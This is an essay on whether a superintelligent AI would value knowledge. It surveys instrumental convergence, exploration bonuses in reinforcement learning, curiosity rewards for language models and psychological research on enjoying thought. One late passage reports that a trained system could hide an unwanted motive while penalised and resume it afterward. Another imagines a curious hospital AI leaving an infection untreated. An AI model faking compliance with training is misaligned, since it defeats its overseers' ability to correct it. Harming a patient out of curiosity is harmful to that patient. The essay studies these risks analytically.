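Some philosophers dispute that agents have to protect their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time it stops pursuing the goal, it no longer has it. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gives the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button. The critic thinks she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but chooses not to press the button.

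The critic seems right about any agent that wants a blue wall to exist, as opposed to one that only wants to do whatever it currently wants. But the dispute has little bearing on whether a superintelligence would be curious. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right, the cube machine could give up cubes without being irrational, but it would still have no reason to take up curiosity instead.

The one clear exception is a machine forced to change its goals. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that a more powerful AI kidnaps a machine that wants only paperclips and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. Obeying might then be the machine's best option, even judged by its original goal. A machine could come to value knowledge for its own sake in the same way, but that would leave unexplained why the stronger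 machine insisted on it.

### Boredom and the cheesecake eater

Boredom pushes people away from activities that have stopped teaching them anything. *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that information matters so much to learning that people and animals may have come to value it independently of any immediate reward, and to find behaviour that yields no information unpleasant. One might think that every intelligent agent needs something like boredom, because otherwise it would repeat itself forever and miss better options.

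Decision theorists treat this problem as a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. An agent exploits when it takes the best option it knows, and explores when it tries another in case it is better. The textbook version has a row of levers. Suppose an agent knows a lever that always pays 5, and there is one untried lever that always pays 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise always pays nothing. The agent can try the new lever once and then keep whichever is better:

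| Pulls left | Expected total if it stays | Expected total if it tries the new lever first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 |
| 100 | 500 | 596 |

On average, the agent loses 3 on its first pull of the new lever and gains 1 on each later pull, so trying it is worthwhile only if the agent has enough time left to use what it learns. Yudkowsky wonders in his 2009 essay *In Praise of Boredom* whether this is why people seem to tolerate repetition better as they get older. By the same calculation, once an agent has found a lever that yields 10 and knows that none yields more, it should stop exploring for good and pull that lever every time.

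Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to make it from. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it might spend its first million years using up a whole galaxy on experiments, without making the same cheesecake twice. Meanwhile, it would investigate any technology that had the slightest chance of helping. Once further experiments offered only tiny gains, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

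The example shows that an agent can explore brilliantly and then stop without making any mistake in its reasoning. How soon it stops depends on its goal. A cheesecake can only be improved so far, but a machine that wanted to prove as many deep theorems as possible might always need new methods. A machine with rivals would also have to keep finding out what they were doing. Either machine might explore for as long as it existed, and it would look to us as if it hated repetition.

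Human boredom also has features that the trade-off doesn't explain. In the 2009 essay, Yudkowsky points out that people don't get bored with breathing but do get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers over and over. Slightly changing the colours wouldn't help, he says, but an alien with a narrower idea of sameness might count each shade as a new game and play forever. One commenter objected that many people are content to win in the same way year after year, so Yudkowsky may have been describing his own kind of boredom.

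In Scientific American, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou describes boredom more broadly, as a function that alerts an agent when a situation falls short of its expectations and pushes it to do something else. A machine could have boredom in this sense, and the cheesecake eater arguably does when it abandons a disappointing recipe. But what bores a machine depends on what it wants, and a billion galaxies of identical cheesecake would not bore the cheesecake eater.

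### Minds that can be copied

The writer Gwern Branwen adds an argument from biology in a comment under Soares's post, also published separately as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. A kitten plays at hunting because it has to learn to hunt before its survival depends on it. It has to start almost from nothing because nobody can copy a grown cat's brain into a kitten, and a genome can't hold everything the cat has learned.

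A robot cat would not need months of play, because its makers could copy a trained network into every new body. The network would only have to adjust to small differences between bodies. Robots that have practised in many randomly varied simulations can make adjustments like this in seconds or minutes.

Branwen thinks curiosity depends on circumstances in the same way. Curiosity helps an animal only if its surroundings are unpredictable enough to be worth studying, and if the animal can remember what it finds and will live long enough to benefit. This would explain why the young are more curious than the old, and why plants are not curious at all. Circumstances are different for machines that share experience, because one machine's discovery can be useful to all the others.

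Suppose testing a new way to grip a tool takes an hour, and the new grip saves one second a day. A single robot that lasts five years would save about 30 minutes, so the test isn't worth an hour of its time. If 10,000 robots can use the result, they save about 5,000 hours in total. None of them needs to like experimenting. It may be enough that each robot occasionally does something random and sends the others a record of what happened.

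Branwen suggests that a good explorer may look like the opposite of a curious one. In a method called posterior sampling, each machine draws one hypothesis at random, with likelier hypotheses drawn more often, and acts as if that hypothesis were certain. If there is a 60 percent chance of ore in the north, 30 percent in the east and 10 percent in the west, then out of 100 robots, about 60 will head north, 30 east and 10 west. Some will fail badly, and the rest will learn from their failure.

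The argument works well against the idea that every intelligent machine must be curious. It is weaker when applied to a population of machines, which could use each discovery many times and so would have more reason to explore than a lone animal. Copying saves the machines from relearning old things, but a superintelligence would also have to learn things that no machine or human had ever known. Something, with or without a curiosity drive, would have to think of new hypotheses before any robot could commit itself to one.

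### Where the calculation gives out

The value of unforeseeable discoveries is easy to estimate when they are fairly common, as with the patches of dirt, but much harder when nearly all the value comes from a few enormous finds. Suppose that each investigation uses 10 units of resources, and that one in 20,000 yields 1,000,000 units. The average investigation yields 50 units, five times what it uses. But an agent that makes 10,000 investigations has about a 61 percent chance of finding nothing. If an agent that has found nothing goes by its own record, it will conclude that investigating is a waste of effort and give up, while an agent with a stubborn love of finding out will carry on and do better.

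Branwen's sharing machines could solve this problem. If 10,000 of them pooled their records, they would have 100 million investigations and about 5,000 finds to learn from. But some kinds of discovery, such as the opening of a new branch of physics, have happened only a few times in history, so pooling could not provide thousands of examples. An agent's estimate of what the next one is worth would then depend mostly on its starting assumptions, and if those were optimistic, it would behave much like a curious agent.

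Calculation also takes time, so Schmidhuber's point that real machines need shortcuts applies here too. One shortcut might be to investigate any measurement that is further off than it should be. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something similar when they describe an AI that tests its surroundings at random and sets aside time for topics that look unimportant, because experience has shown that this is useful in the long run.

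If a rule of thumb worked better than the calculation, even the cube machine would have a reason to install it, to make more cubes. The fourth step of the argument is therefore sound only for an agent that already handles unforeseeable discoveries well, a condition that Yudkowsky and Soares state. But the cube machine would treat the rule as a tool and remove it if it stopped helping. Limited computing power is a good reason to expect a superintelligence to have curious habits, but not to expect it to want knowledge for its own sake.

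It might be very hard to tell from outside whether a superintelligence wanted knowledge for its own sake or only as a means. Checking whether it gives up too much for information works only if the observer knows what the information is worth in practice. For unforeseeable discoveries, the observer may have only the machine's own estimate. If a superintelligence studied beetles for a thousand years, it might find them interesting in themselves, or it might have decided that knowledge about them could turn out to be useful.

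A better test would be to remove the practical purpose, as with the retired doctor. An agent that cared only about later benefits would stop investigating if it learned that it would be shut down tomorrow and could pass nothing on, while a curious agent might continue. This test would be hard to run on a superintelligence, though, and waiting for the difference to show might take a very long time, because the cheesecake eater would look like an enthusiastic experimenter for its first million years.

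### A machine that starts out curious

The fifth step concerns machines that already have a curiosity drive. In *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Bostrom that a machine may delete a drive that only serves its other goals. They regard curiosity as a rough substitute for estimating the value of information, and a clever enough machine could estimate that value directly.

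This applies only if the machine has not come to value curiosity for its own sake. A machine that had understanding among its final goals would refuse to become indifferent to it, for the same reason that the cube machine refuses to become happy. The cube argument applies to whatever final goals a machine already has, so it is as good a reason to expect a curious machine to stay curious as it is to doubt that an incurious one would become curious.

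Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a machine could start out this way. They say that language models may get some useful strategies mixed into their final goals, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They expect these to look quite different from human curiosity, but an AI could love finding things out even if its love were unlike ours. In people, at least, a means can easily become an end. Someone who has driven the same road to the grocery store a hundred times may miss it after moving to another city, even though they only took it to buy food.

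## The view that training decides

On the training view, whether a machine came to love investigation would depend on the tasks and rewards it learned from. It could develop that love without deciding to, much as a driver can come to love the road to the grocery store and miss it later.

Most of the argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and gets a numerical reward for how well it did. Training then adjusts the program so that whatever led to a high reward becomes more likely. The program needn't end up wanting reward. Similarly, evolution favoured ancestors who looked into things because this helped them survive and have children, but their descendants study distant galaxies out of curiosity, not in order to have children.

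### How a means becomes an end

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues produced a small version of this in a toy environment. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes the experiment. An agent was rewarded for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. During training there were more boxes than keys, so every key was worth picking up. The researchers then put the agent in places with more keys than boxes. It kept skilfully collecting keys, although most of them were now useless.

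Finding things out is useful in far more tasks than keys are. In the first version of that paper, Ngo (2022) lists curiosity, along with making money, among the goals that training may strengthen because they help in many environments. He thinks a system could come to value curiosity even if nobody rewarded it directly. As an early sign, he cites DeepMind agents that learned to experiment and use simple tools when trained on a wide range of tasks.

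Ngo has since called such goals "convergent final goals". The name adapts Bostrom's idea that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. If knowledge helps with almost everything, training an AI on almost anything will reward it for pursuing knowledge, and it may come to do so partly for its own sake. Ngo would prefer AIs to pursue such goals only as a means to what people want.

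One objection is that a system could earn as much reward, or slightly more, by working out what each task required and investigating only when that helped. Suppose investigating takes effort worth 1 unit of reward, and brings a reward of 10 in 95 tasks out of 100 and nothing in the other five. A system that always investigates averages 8.5 per task, and one that investigates only when it helps averages 8.55. This difference is so small that training might never remove the habit of always investigating. If investigating were useless in half of the tasks, the averages would be 4 and 4.5, and training would push much harder toward the second system. So a love of investigation should be most common in systems whose training rarely penalised pointless investigation.

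In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) considers an imagined AI that can do the work of a research engineer. He suggests it might develop a curiosity drive, because learning important things is often useful, and something like boredom, because repetitive situations are often traps. He and two colleagues estimated the chance that such stand-ins for reward would feature prominently among the AI's goals at 50, 80 and 50 percent. These figures cover everything from curiosity to a fondness for making scores go up, so the chance for curiosity alone should be lower. Kokotajlo also notes that the AI might instead learn the goals its developers intended, since those would earn high reward too.

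When several goals earn the same reward, it is hard to predict which one a system will learn. Kokotajlo calls such prediction "more an art than a science" and gives the example of a small neural network that learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In training, the goal of reaching the cheese would have worked as well as the goal of reaching the corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network went past it to the corner.

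### Curiosity that developers put in on purpose

Developers may also write curiosity into the reward themselves. Some people who work on AI safety expect this because outside rewards are often rare, which is much the same reason Schmidhuber gave. They think developers will use a curiosity reward once they find that it makes their systems more capable.

They also think it would make the systems less safe. An AI that runs a hospital ward should study an infection only as far as this helps the patient. If it also found infections fascinating, it would have some reason to leave one untreated and see what happened. A more capable AI would be better at satisfying this curiosity at the patient's expense.

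On this account, developers might be able to switch off the curiosity reward once a system was intelligent enough to investigate whenever its other goals required it. But that wouldn't undo what the system had already learned from the reward, and it might still like investigating.

### Paying an agent to be surprised

With the simplest curiosity reward, an agent predicts what it will see after its next action, acts, and receives a reward in proportion to its error. As it learns about one place, its errors there shrink, so it gets more reward by moving somewhere unfamiliar.

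Schmidhuber's first curious program was rewarded for prediction errors, so it could get stuck in front of static. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists several causes of prediction error: the agent may have seen too little of something, the thing may be random, the agent may lack the information or the kind of model it needs, or its learning may have failed. The problem arises because the agent gets the same reward whatever the cause, though only the first is a good reason to look again.

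Schmidhuber's own fix was to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction errors, but Burda and colleagues say that this usually takes too much computation to use on a large scale. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) tried a fix that needs less computation, making the agent ignore anything that has no connection with its own actions. They give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which an agent could watch forever without learning to predict each leaf.

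To do this, they trained one network to look at the scene before and after an action and guess what the action had been. This network has no reason to keep track of the leaves, because they don't help it guess. A second network then predicts the next scene, described only in the features that the first network found useful. The reward is

reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where η is a constant that sets the size of the reward.

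Pathak and colleagues tested this in a maze of nine rooms built from the game Doom, where the only outside reward was for finding a vest. Starting 270 steps from the vest, an ordinary learning program never learned to find it, while the same program with a curiosity reward succeeded every time. From 350 steps away, the ordinary program still never succeeded, and the one with the curiosity reward succeeded in two-thirds of its runs, though each program had only three. When the researchers filled 40 percent of the picture with static, the program with the curiosity reward still got a perfect score from 270 steps away, but a version that tried to predict every pixel did much worse.

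In Super Mario Bros., the agent received no reward from the game. It crossed more than 30 percent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, probably because dying stopped it from seeing new parts of the level. It got no further because crossing a pit required a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent fell in every time, so it never received any reward for what lay beyond.

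This repair might still fail if the agent could make the noise itself. An agent that can toss a coin has some reason to watch it, but will never learn to predict the result. Burda and colleagues therefore changed what the agent has to predict. They fixed a neural network at random settings and trained a second network to predict its output for each screen the agent saw. The second network does well on familiar screens and badly on new ones. The same screen always has the same right answer, so in principle randomness no longer causes errors.

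They tried it on six Atari games in which rewards are rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, the best known of them, a player has to find keys and cross rooms full of deadly obstacles. Some of the average scores were:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program without a curiosity reward | 2,497 | 105 | 0 |
| Program rewarded for errors about the game's next screen | 400 | 33 | 1,712 |
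| Program rewarded for errors about the fixed network | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 |

The second program scored low in Montezuma's Revenge because it ran into a real case of the noisy-TV problem. The researchers had made the controls slightly unreliable by sometimes repeating the previous action. The program went back and forth between two rooms because, at the boundary, it could never predict whether one more step would take it across.

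These experiments partly support the claim that capable systems need curiosity rewards, at least when other rewards are scarce. But a curiosity reward didn't help in Pitfall!, another of the six games, and in Montezuma's Revenge it didn't teach the program to plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, and a player must save two keys for the last two doors. The program usually used its keys on the first doors it found. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) later found that an older bonus, based on an estimate of how often the agent had seen similar screens, did as well in Montezuma's Revenge as several newer ones. Most methods also did better than in their inventors' tests, mainly because they were now combined with a stronger learning program.

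The most successful of these rewards may also have little to do with knowledge. An agent can't learn how the game works from the output of a random network. If training with this reward left a lasting motive, it might be a taste for unfamiliar screens, which an agent could satisfy without understanding any of them.

### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Language models, by contrast, have already learned a great deal from text when they begin reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), they explore mainly through chance. The model picks each next word partly at random, so it produces different attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens the ones that work. Curiosity rewards are one of several additions to this method. Models trained mostly without them have become very capable, which counts against the idea that developers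 will find them indispensable.

One argument for adding curiosity rewards anyway is that training tends to make a model's attempts more alike, and a model that always tries the same approach can't discover a better one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) describes a method in which a model learns to reason by comparing its own attempts, which works only if the attempts differ. The method therefore adds a curiosity reward for reasoning steps to which the model assigned a low probability.

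In another method, *CDE* (2025), short for curiosity-driven exploration, the model earns a bonus for answers whose wording it finds surprising. A model could exploit such a bonus by writing strange nonsense, so the bonus can never exceed a fixed fraction of the reward for the answer itself, and it counts for less as training goes on. In simplified form:

total reward = r + w × min(κ|r|, αB)

Here r is the ordinary reward, B measures surprise, α scales it, κ sets the cap, and w shrinks over time. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, κ is 0.5, and αB is 0.8. A surprising right answer then earns 1.5 at the start of training, when w is 1, but only 1.05 when w has fallen to 0.1. A surprising wrong answer earns nothing at either point.

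*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that encouraging novel answers improves "verifier efficiency", meaning that a checker goes through fewer of a model's answers to find a correct one. It argues that reinforcement learning will need deliberate exploration to teach models truly new behaviour, but says it is unclear which techniques from video games, if any, will work for large language models.

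*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, 2026) objects to calling these bonuses curiosity. It grants that they can be useful, but points out that *CDE* and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* measure how unusual the model's own output is, not whether the model has learned anything about the world. By contrast, the WorldLLM system keeps a list of hypotheses, written in ordinary sentences, about how its surroundings will respond. It gets no outside reward, and it chooses actions likely to show where the hypotheses are wrong.

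If training made a model like what these bonuses reward, it would like producing things that were unusual by its own standards. That motive is closer to a wish to be original than to a wish to know, and a superintelligence could have it without being interested in anything outside itself.

### After the bonus stops

The Mario agent provides some evidence about whether curiosity lasts after the reward for it ends. Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level and ran it on the third without any further learning. They compared this with agents that trained on the third level, using only the curiosity reward:

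| Agent | Average distance on the third level |
|---|---|
| Trained on the first level, then run unchanged | 319 |
| Trained on the first level, then on the third | 98 |
| Trained only on the third level, for as long as the agent above spent there | 12 |
| Trained only on the third level, for more than three times as long | 42 |

The unchanged agent went furthest, although reward no longer influenced it. The agent that kept learning reached a point it couldn't pass, where it saw nothing new and so received almost no reward. Without enough reward to sustain it, its exploration gradually deteriorated, which Pathak and colleagues compare to boredom. So exploration outlasted the reward only in the agent that had stopped learning.

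It is doubtful whether the unchanged agent wanted to see new things. Ngo distinguishes between following heuristics, which lead straight from a situation to an action, and pursuing goals, which involves comparing possible outcomes. In 2022 he thought most trained systems mainly followed heuristics. The Mario agent probably did too. When run unchanged on the second level, which is set at night and looks quite different, it covered an average distance of only 32. A taste for novelty should have made the night level attractive, though the agent may have done badly just because it did not recognise the obstacles.

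Burda and colleagues' agent showed what looks more like a motive. Once it had collected all the game rewards it knew how to get reliably, it often began to play with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. They suggest that it did this because such moments were rare in its experience. But the agent was still being rewarded for novelty, so its behavior doesn't show what it would have done once that reward stopped.

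The agent that collected useless keys is better evidence that a system can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its purpose, because the agent pursued the keys competently in new surroundings. Researchers could test curiosity in a similar way by training two systems on the same tasks, one with a reward for learning about its surroundings, and then removing that reward. Each system would then choose between two equally useful actions, one of which also revealed something it could never use. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a related test, in which a curious agent should prefer the more informative of two similar actions and lose this preference when its curiosity signal is switched off. An agent that had come to want knowledge for its own sake would keep the preference.

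The test should also continue training both systems on tasks where idle investigation reduces their reward, to see how quickly the preference disappears. Ngo suggests that goals learned early in training might tend to stay strong, as curiosity and territoriality have in humans since our animal ancestors acquired them. If so, a bonus that fades, like the one in *CDE*, might have a lasting effect.

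### Whether the motive would survive reflection

A superintelligence could examine its own motives and perhaps change them. Bostrom's argument implies that it would keep its curiosity if curiosity was a final goal, but might delete it if it only served other goals. A motive produced by training may not fit clearly into either category. In *Value systematization*, Ngo doubts that motives can always be divided into final goals and drives that serve them, and describes another way an agent might lose its curiosity.

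He compares reflection on values to progress in physics, where a simple theory replaces several older ones by treating them as special cases. Utilitarians reason similarly when they decide that honesty, kindness and fairness only ever mattered because they served people's welfare. An AI that valued curiosity, access to tools and large stocks of resources might likewise conclude that it had really valued power over the world all along. It would then seek knowledge only when knowledge brought power. This seriously challenges the idea that a curious machine would protect its curiosity, because the machine might give it up while believing it was only clarifying what it had always wanted.

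Ngo also describes an opposing force, conservatism, which is an agent's tendency to preserve the values it already has. People simplify their moral views far more than their other preferences. Hardly anyone who likes both cherries and cheese, for example, feels a need to replace those tastes with a single principle. Ngo expects early human-level AIs to be more conservative than people, because artificial networks have more room than brains and so less need for simplicity. Other values might also turn into curiosity. A machine that liked experiments, explanations and accurate predictions might decide that it valued understanding.

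An intelligent machine might keep its curiosity even after learning that this curiosity was an accident of training. People who learn that evolution gave them their love of their children don't usually try to get rid of it. Knowing where a motive came from is a reason to drop it only for someone who judges it by other motives.

A machine that understood its training might even protect its curiosity from its developers. Ngo and colleagues point out that a system with unwanted goals could behave as its trainers wished, because training changes a system less when it already earns high reward. A curious machine could therefore stop investigating useless things while its trainers penalised this. They would think they had removed the motive, but the machine could start again later.

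A superintelligence might also stay curious only in familiar conditions. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI's goals may be stable in situations like those it trained on but hard to predict elsewhere, just as students with similar values can disagree sharply about strange cases in a philosophy class. A superintelligence deciding how to rewrite its own motives would be in a situation unlike any of its training tasks. Even people who knew exactly how it was trained might be unable to predict whether it would choose to stay curious.

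## The view that love of knowledge is the taste of an educated minority

The intrinsic, instrumental and training views are all about machines. The minority view begins with the people who make predictions about machines, and suggests that some of them have described themselves by mistake. The argument has five premises:

1. Humans are far more intelligent than any other animal.
2. Most humans don't organise their lives around discovering or creating things.
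3. The few who do have mostly had a lot of education.
4. People who write about superintelligence mostly belong to this educated few.
5. People tend to assume that other minds want what they want.

If all of these premises are true, people who forecast a superintelligence that loves knowledge may be describing themselves. If the first two are true, most of the intelligent beings we know of don't live for knowledge, so intelligence probably doesn't bring a love of knowledge with it.

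This view contradicts an assumption made on both sides of the debate, that people in general value knowledge for its own sake. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would be curious, but write that humans see knowledge and insight "as a valuable end in itself". The astronomer Djorgovski (2026) attributes the long human interest in alien life to "innate human curiosity about the Cosmos". If the view is right, these statements are true of astronomers and writers on AI, but not of most people.

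### Suspicions of a self-portrait

Several writers have made parts of this argument, but none draws the whole conclusion. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski comes closest in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk published on Idle Words. He describes a roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who did nothing but lie around, smoke cannabis and play the online game World of Warcraft. He says that anyone who expects every intelligent agent to improve itself and conquer the galaxy is making "unwarranted assumptions about the nature of motivation". He compares believers in superintelligence to nine-year-olds camping in the backyard who mistake their own shadows on the tent for a monster.

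Cegłowski thinks some people imagine a superintelligence as being like themselves, but the trait he has in mind is ambition more than curiosity. He is criticizing people in Silicon Valley who want to reinvent the world and imagine a machine that wants the same. He also thinks that complex minds probably have complex motives, and that this may be part of being intelligent. He suggests that a machine built to make paperclips would very likely spend its time writing poems about them. This is closer to the intrinsic view than to the minority view.

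Other critics accuse clever people of overrating cleverness. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism", and remarks that it is popular with "a lot of guys who like to think". In *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, Venkatesh Rao similarly lists intelligence among the few strengths that tempt people who have them into "narcissistic projections". Both are talking about how much thinking can achieve, so someone could agree with them and still expect a superintelligence to enjoy thinking.

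The charge is more developed in the debate about extraterrestrial life. *In the Galactic Search for Intelligence We May Find Ourselves*, a 1988 essay in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, points out that scientists who imagine messages from aliens expect lessons in physics, chemistry and mathematics, the subjects they value most. It suggests that the nearest alien civilisation might consist entirely of humanities majors. Live Science's *To find intelligent alien life, humans may need to start thinking like an extraterrestrial* reports that Breakthrough Listen, a $100-million search, has asked anthropologists to help find such biases, partly because the scientists who look for aliens are an unusual group even among humans.

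Bostrom borrows an example from Yudkowsky to show how the mistake might happen. Covers of old science fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably never asked whether such a creature would find her attractive, because they thought of attractiveness as a property of the woman. Similarly, a physicist who finds quantum gravity fascinating may think fascination is a property of quantum gravity that any sufficiently intelligent mind would notice.

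But a description that people base on themselves can still be true of others. In *Civilized Life in the Universe* (2006), the historian George Basalla argues that scientists since Kepler have projected human culture onto aliens, and that this discredits the search for them. Dick (2007), in a review of the book, agrees about the projection but denies that it dooms the search. He also objects that Basalla explains the motives of a whole field from the backgrounds of two astronomers, and says a survey of thousands of people would impress him more.

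Researchers could use such a survey here too, to measure how much people enjoy thinking and ask what they expect a superintelligence to want. If people base their forecasts on themselves, those who enjoy thinking most should be the most likely to predict a superintelligence that loves knowledge. Bostrom and Yudkowsky don't fit this pattern, since both have spent their careers on abstract ideas and both warn against assuming that a superintelligence would share their curiosity.

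In Contraptions' *Intelligence Reconsidered*, Rao explains such cases by distinguishing people who think to achieve something from people who think because they enjoy it. He suspects that many of the most vocal writers on AI are brilliant people who don't much enjoy thinking, though he admits this may be unfair. He says they treat thought as a tool and so imagine AIs "in their own image", as machines that think only to get more paperclips. He would prefer a machine that thought for pleasure, and believes the human brain already works that way.

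Critics can say that people who predict a curious superintelligence are describing themselves, but they can say the same of people who predict a paperclip maximiser, so the accusation can't help us choose between the two predictions. The minority view's claim about people in general can help, and psychologists have some evidence about it.

### A scale for the enjoyment of thinking

In psychology, a person's "need for cognition" is how much they seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. *The need for cognition* (Cacioppo and Petty, 1982) introduced a questionnaire to measure it. People rate how much they agree with statements about themselves. A later version includes the statement "I would prefer complex to simple problems".

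Cacioppo and Petty tried out 45 statements on university faculty, whom they expected to have a high need for cognition, and assembly-line workers, whom they expected to have a low one. They kept 34 statements that separated the two groups. Because this method assumes that professors enjoy thinking more than factory workers do, the result can't be used to prove it. A questionnaire made up only of questions that mechanics and florists had answered differently would be certain to show a difference between mechanics and florists.

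The later studies are more informative. Among 400 undergraduates, the answers mostly reflected a single trait, so someone who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest. This trait was unrelated to test anxiety. In a study of 104 people, it was also unrelated to the wish to make a good impression, which makes it less likely that high scorers were merely showing off. It was correlated with higher general intelligence. Finally, Cacioppo and Petty asked people about a simple and a complex version of the same task. Attitudes to the two versions differed only when the researchers took need for cognition into account.

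These results show that people differ in how much they enjoy thinking, but they don't show that only a minority enjoys it. The scale compares people with one another and has no agreed score at which a love of thinking begins. If we count only the top tenth of scorers as loving thinking, nine people out of ten won't qualify, however much they enjoy a hard problem.

Enjoying thought is also different from wanting knowledge. A man who does chess puzzles might score high without wanting to learn about the world, while a neighbour who is curious about everyone on the street might score low. Still, the traits overlap a good deal. *The Relationship of Need for Cognition and Typical Intellectual Engagement with Intelligence* (Schweitzer, Lindenberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a single factor explained 67 percent of the variation across several scales for curiosity and similar traits.

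### How closely enjoyment follows ability

Schweitzer and colleagues combined dozens of studies to measure how strongly the enjoyment of thinking goes with intelligence. They included need for cognition and typical intellectual engagement, a very similar trait that also covers habits such as reading. A correlation of 0 would mean that enjoyment and ability have no tendency to rise together, and 1 would mean they rise in perfect step.

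The last column of this table converts each correlation into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with more of the ability also enjoys thinking more. The calculation assumes that both traits follow a bell curve.

| Ability | People tested | Correlation | Chance that the abler person enjoys thinking more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquired knowledge | 14,651 | 0.26 | 58% |
| General intelligence | 8,479 | 0.23 | 57% |
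| Solving unfamiliar problems | 25,367 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Holding information in mind | 5,921 | 0.15 | 55% |
| Switching between tasks | 1,727 | 0.01 | 50% |

A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time, so knowing which of two people is more intelligent tells us very little about which of them enjoys thinking more. With a correlation of 0.23, nearly a third of people with an IQ of 130 (higher than about 98 percent of the population) would enjoy thinking less than the average person, so Cegłowski's roommate may not have been so unusual.

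The true link could be somewhat stronger than measured, because many intelligence tests have time limits and, as Schweitzer and colleagues point out, people who love thinking often like to take their time over a problem. Results also vary between groups. The researchers estimate that a new study would probably find a correlation of −0.01 to 0.35 between love of thinking and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Even at 0.35, many intelligent people would not especially enjoy thinking.

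They also suggest that the link is weak because intelligence tests measure the best that people can do, whereas personality questionnaires measure what people usually do. Definitions of superintelligence also concern the best that a machine can do, so they give little indication of how it would choose to spend its time.

This evidence supports part of the minority view. People have very similar brains, yet even equally intelligent people differ widely in how much they enjoy thinking, so something besides intelligence must affect how strong the motive is. This counts against the idea that a mind automatically becomes more curious as it becomes more able.

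Variation among humans is less of a problem for the milder claim that every intelligent mind is curious to some degree. People also differ in how much they enjoy food, but nobody concludes that only a minority feel hunger. A low score on the questionnaire doesn't mean that someone has no curiosity, and variation could refute the milder claim only if it included a group of intelligent people who had none.

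### Extending the line to a superintelligence

A defender of the intrinsic view could reply that the correlation, though weak, is positive. With a correlation of 0.23, people who score 15 IQ points higher enjoy thinking 0.23 standard deviations more, on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average.) If the trend held for a machine with an IQ of 250, ten standard deviations above the human average, the machine would enjoy thinking 2.3 standard deviations more than the average person, and more than about 99 percent of people. A superintelligence might enjoy it even more.

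One reason to distrust this calculation is that it extends a line far beyond the data. A ten-year-old who is 140 centimetres tall and has been growing 6 centimetres a year will not be 3.8 metres tall at fifty, because growth stops for reasons that a chart of childhood heights doesn't show. The enjoyment of thinking might also level off, or even decline once nearly every problem became easy.

A more serious difficulty is that people may become intelligent partly by enjoying thought. Similarly, stronger people probably enjoy exercise more than weaker people do, largely because those who enjoy exercise do more of it and become strong. A crane is stronger than any of them, but it got its strength from engineers and doesn't enjoy exercise. A machine that became intelligent in some other way than people do might likewise not enjoy thought.

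Some psychologists think enjoyment helps build ability. Von Stumm and Ackerman (2013), in *Investment and intellect*, reviewed theories on which certain personality traits determine when, where and how people invest effort in their intellect, and so affect how their abilities grow. They identified 34 such traits, including need for cognition. The results in the table fit these theories fairly well. Enjoyment is most closely associated with acquired knowledge, which a person gains by reading and asking questions, and hardly at all with the ability to switch between tasks.

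Ability could also lead to enjoyment. Bright children succeed at hard problems, and success may make them want more. Studies that follow young people over time have mixed results. In one that Schweitzer and colleagues describe, neither acquired knowledge nor skill at unfamiliar problems predicted changes in adolescents' need for cognition. In another, skill at unfamiliar problems predicted a moderate change in need for cognition over one year, but need for cognition also predicted gains in that skill, so each may strengthen the other.

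The defender's argument works only if ability leads to enjoyment, in machines as well as in people. If people come to love thinking because they are rewarded for succeeding at it, a machine might too, provided reward shaped its motives in a similar way. This would support the training view more than the intrinsic view, because the love of thinking would come from past rewards for success and not from intelligence alone.

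Even a study of 25,367 people also includes only one kind of mind. It can show which traits go together in brains like ours, but not which would go together in a machine with a different design. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains have the same layers and types of neuron, and they are close neighbours in that space.

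If the curiosity of clever humans is poor evidence of whether a superintelligence would be curious, so is the indifference of other humans, which the minority view relies on. Differences among humans provide counterexamples that refute the claim that intelligence always produces a strong love of thinking, but they don't show how common that love would be among superintelligent machines.

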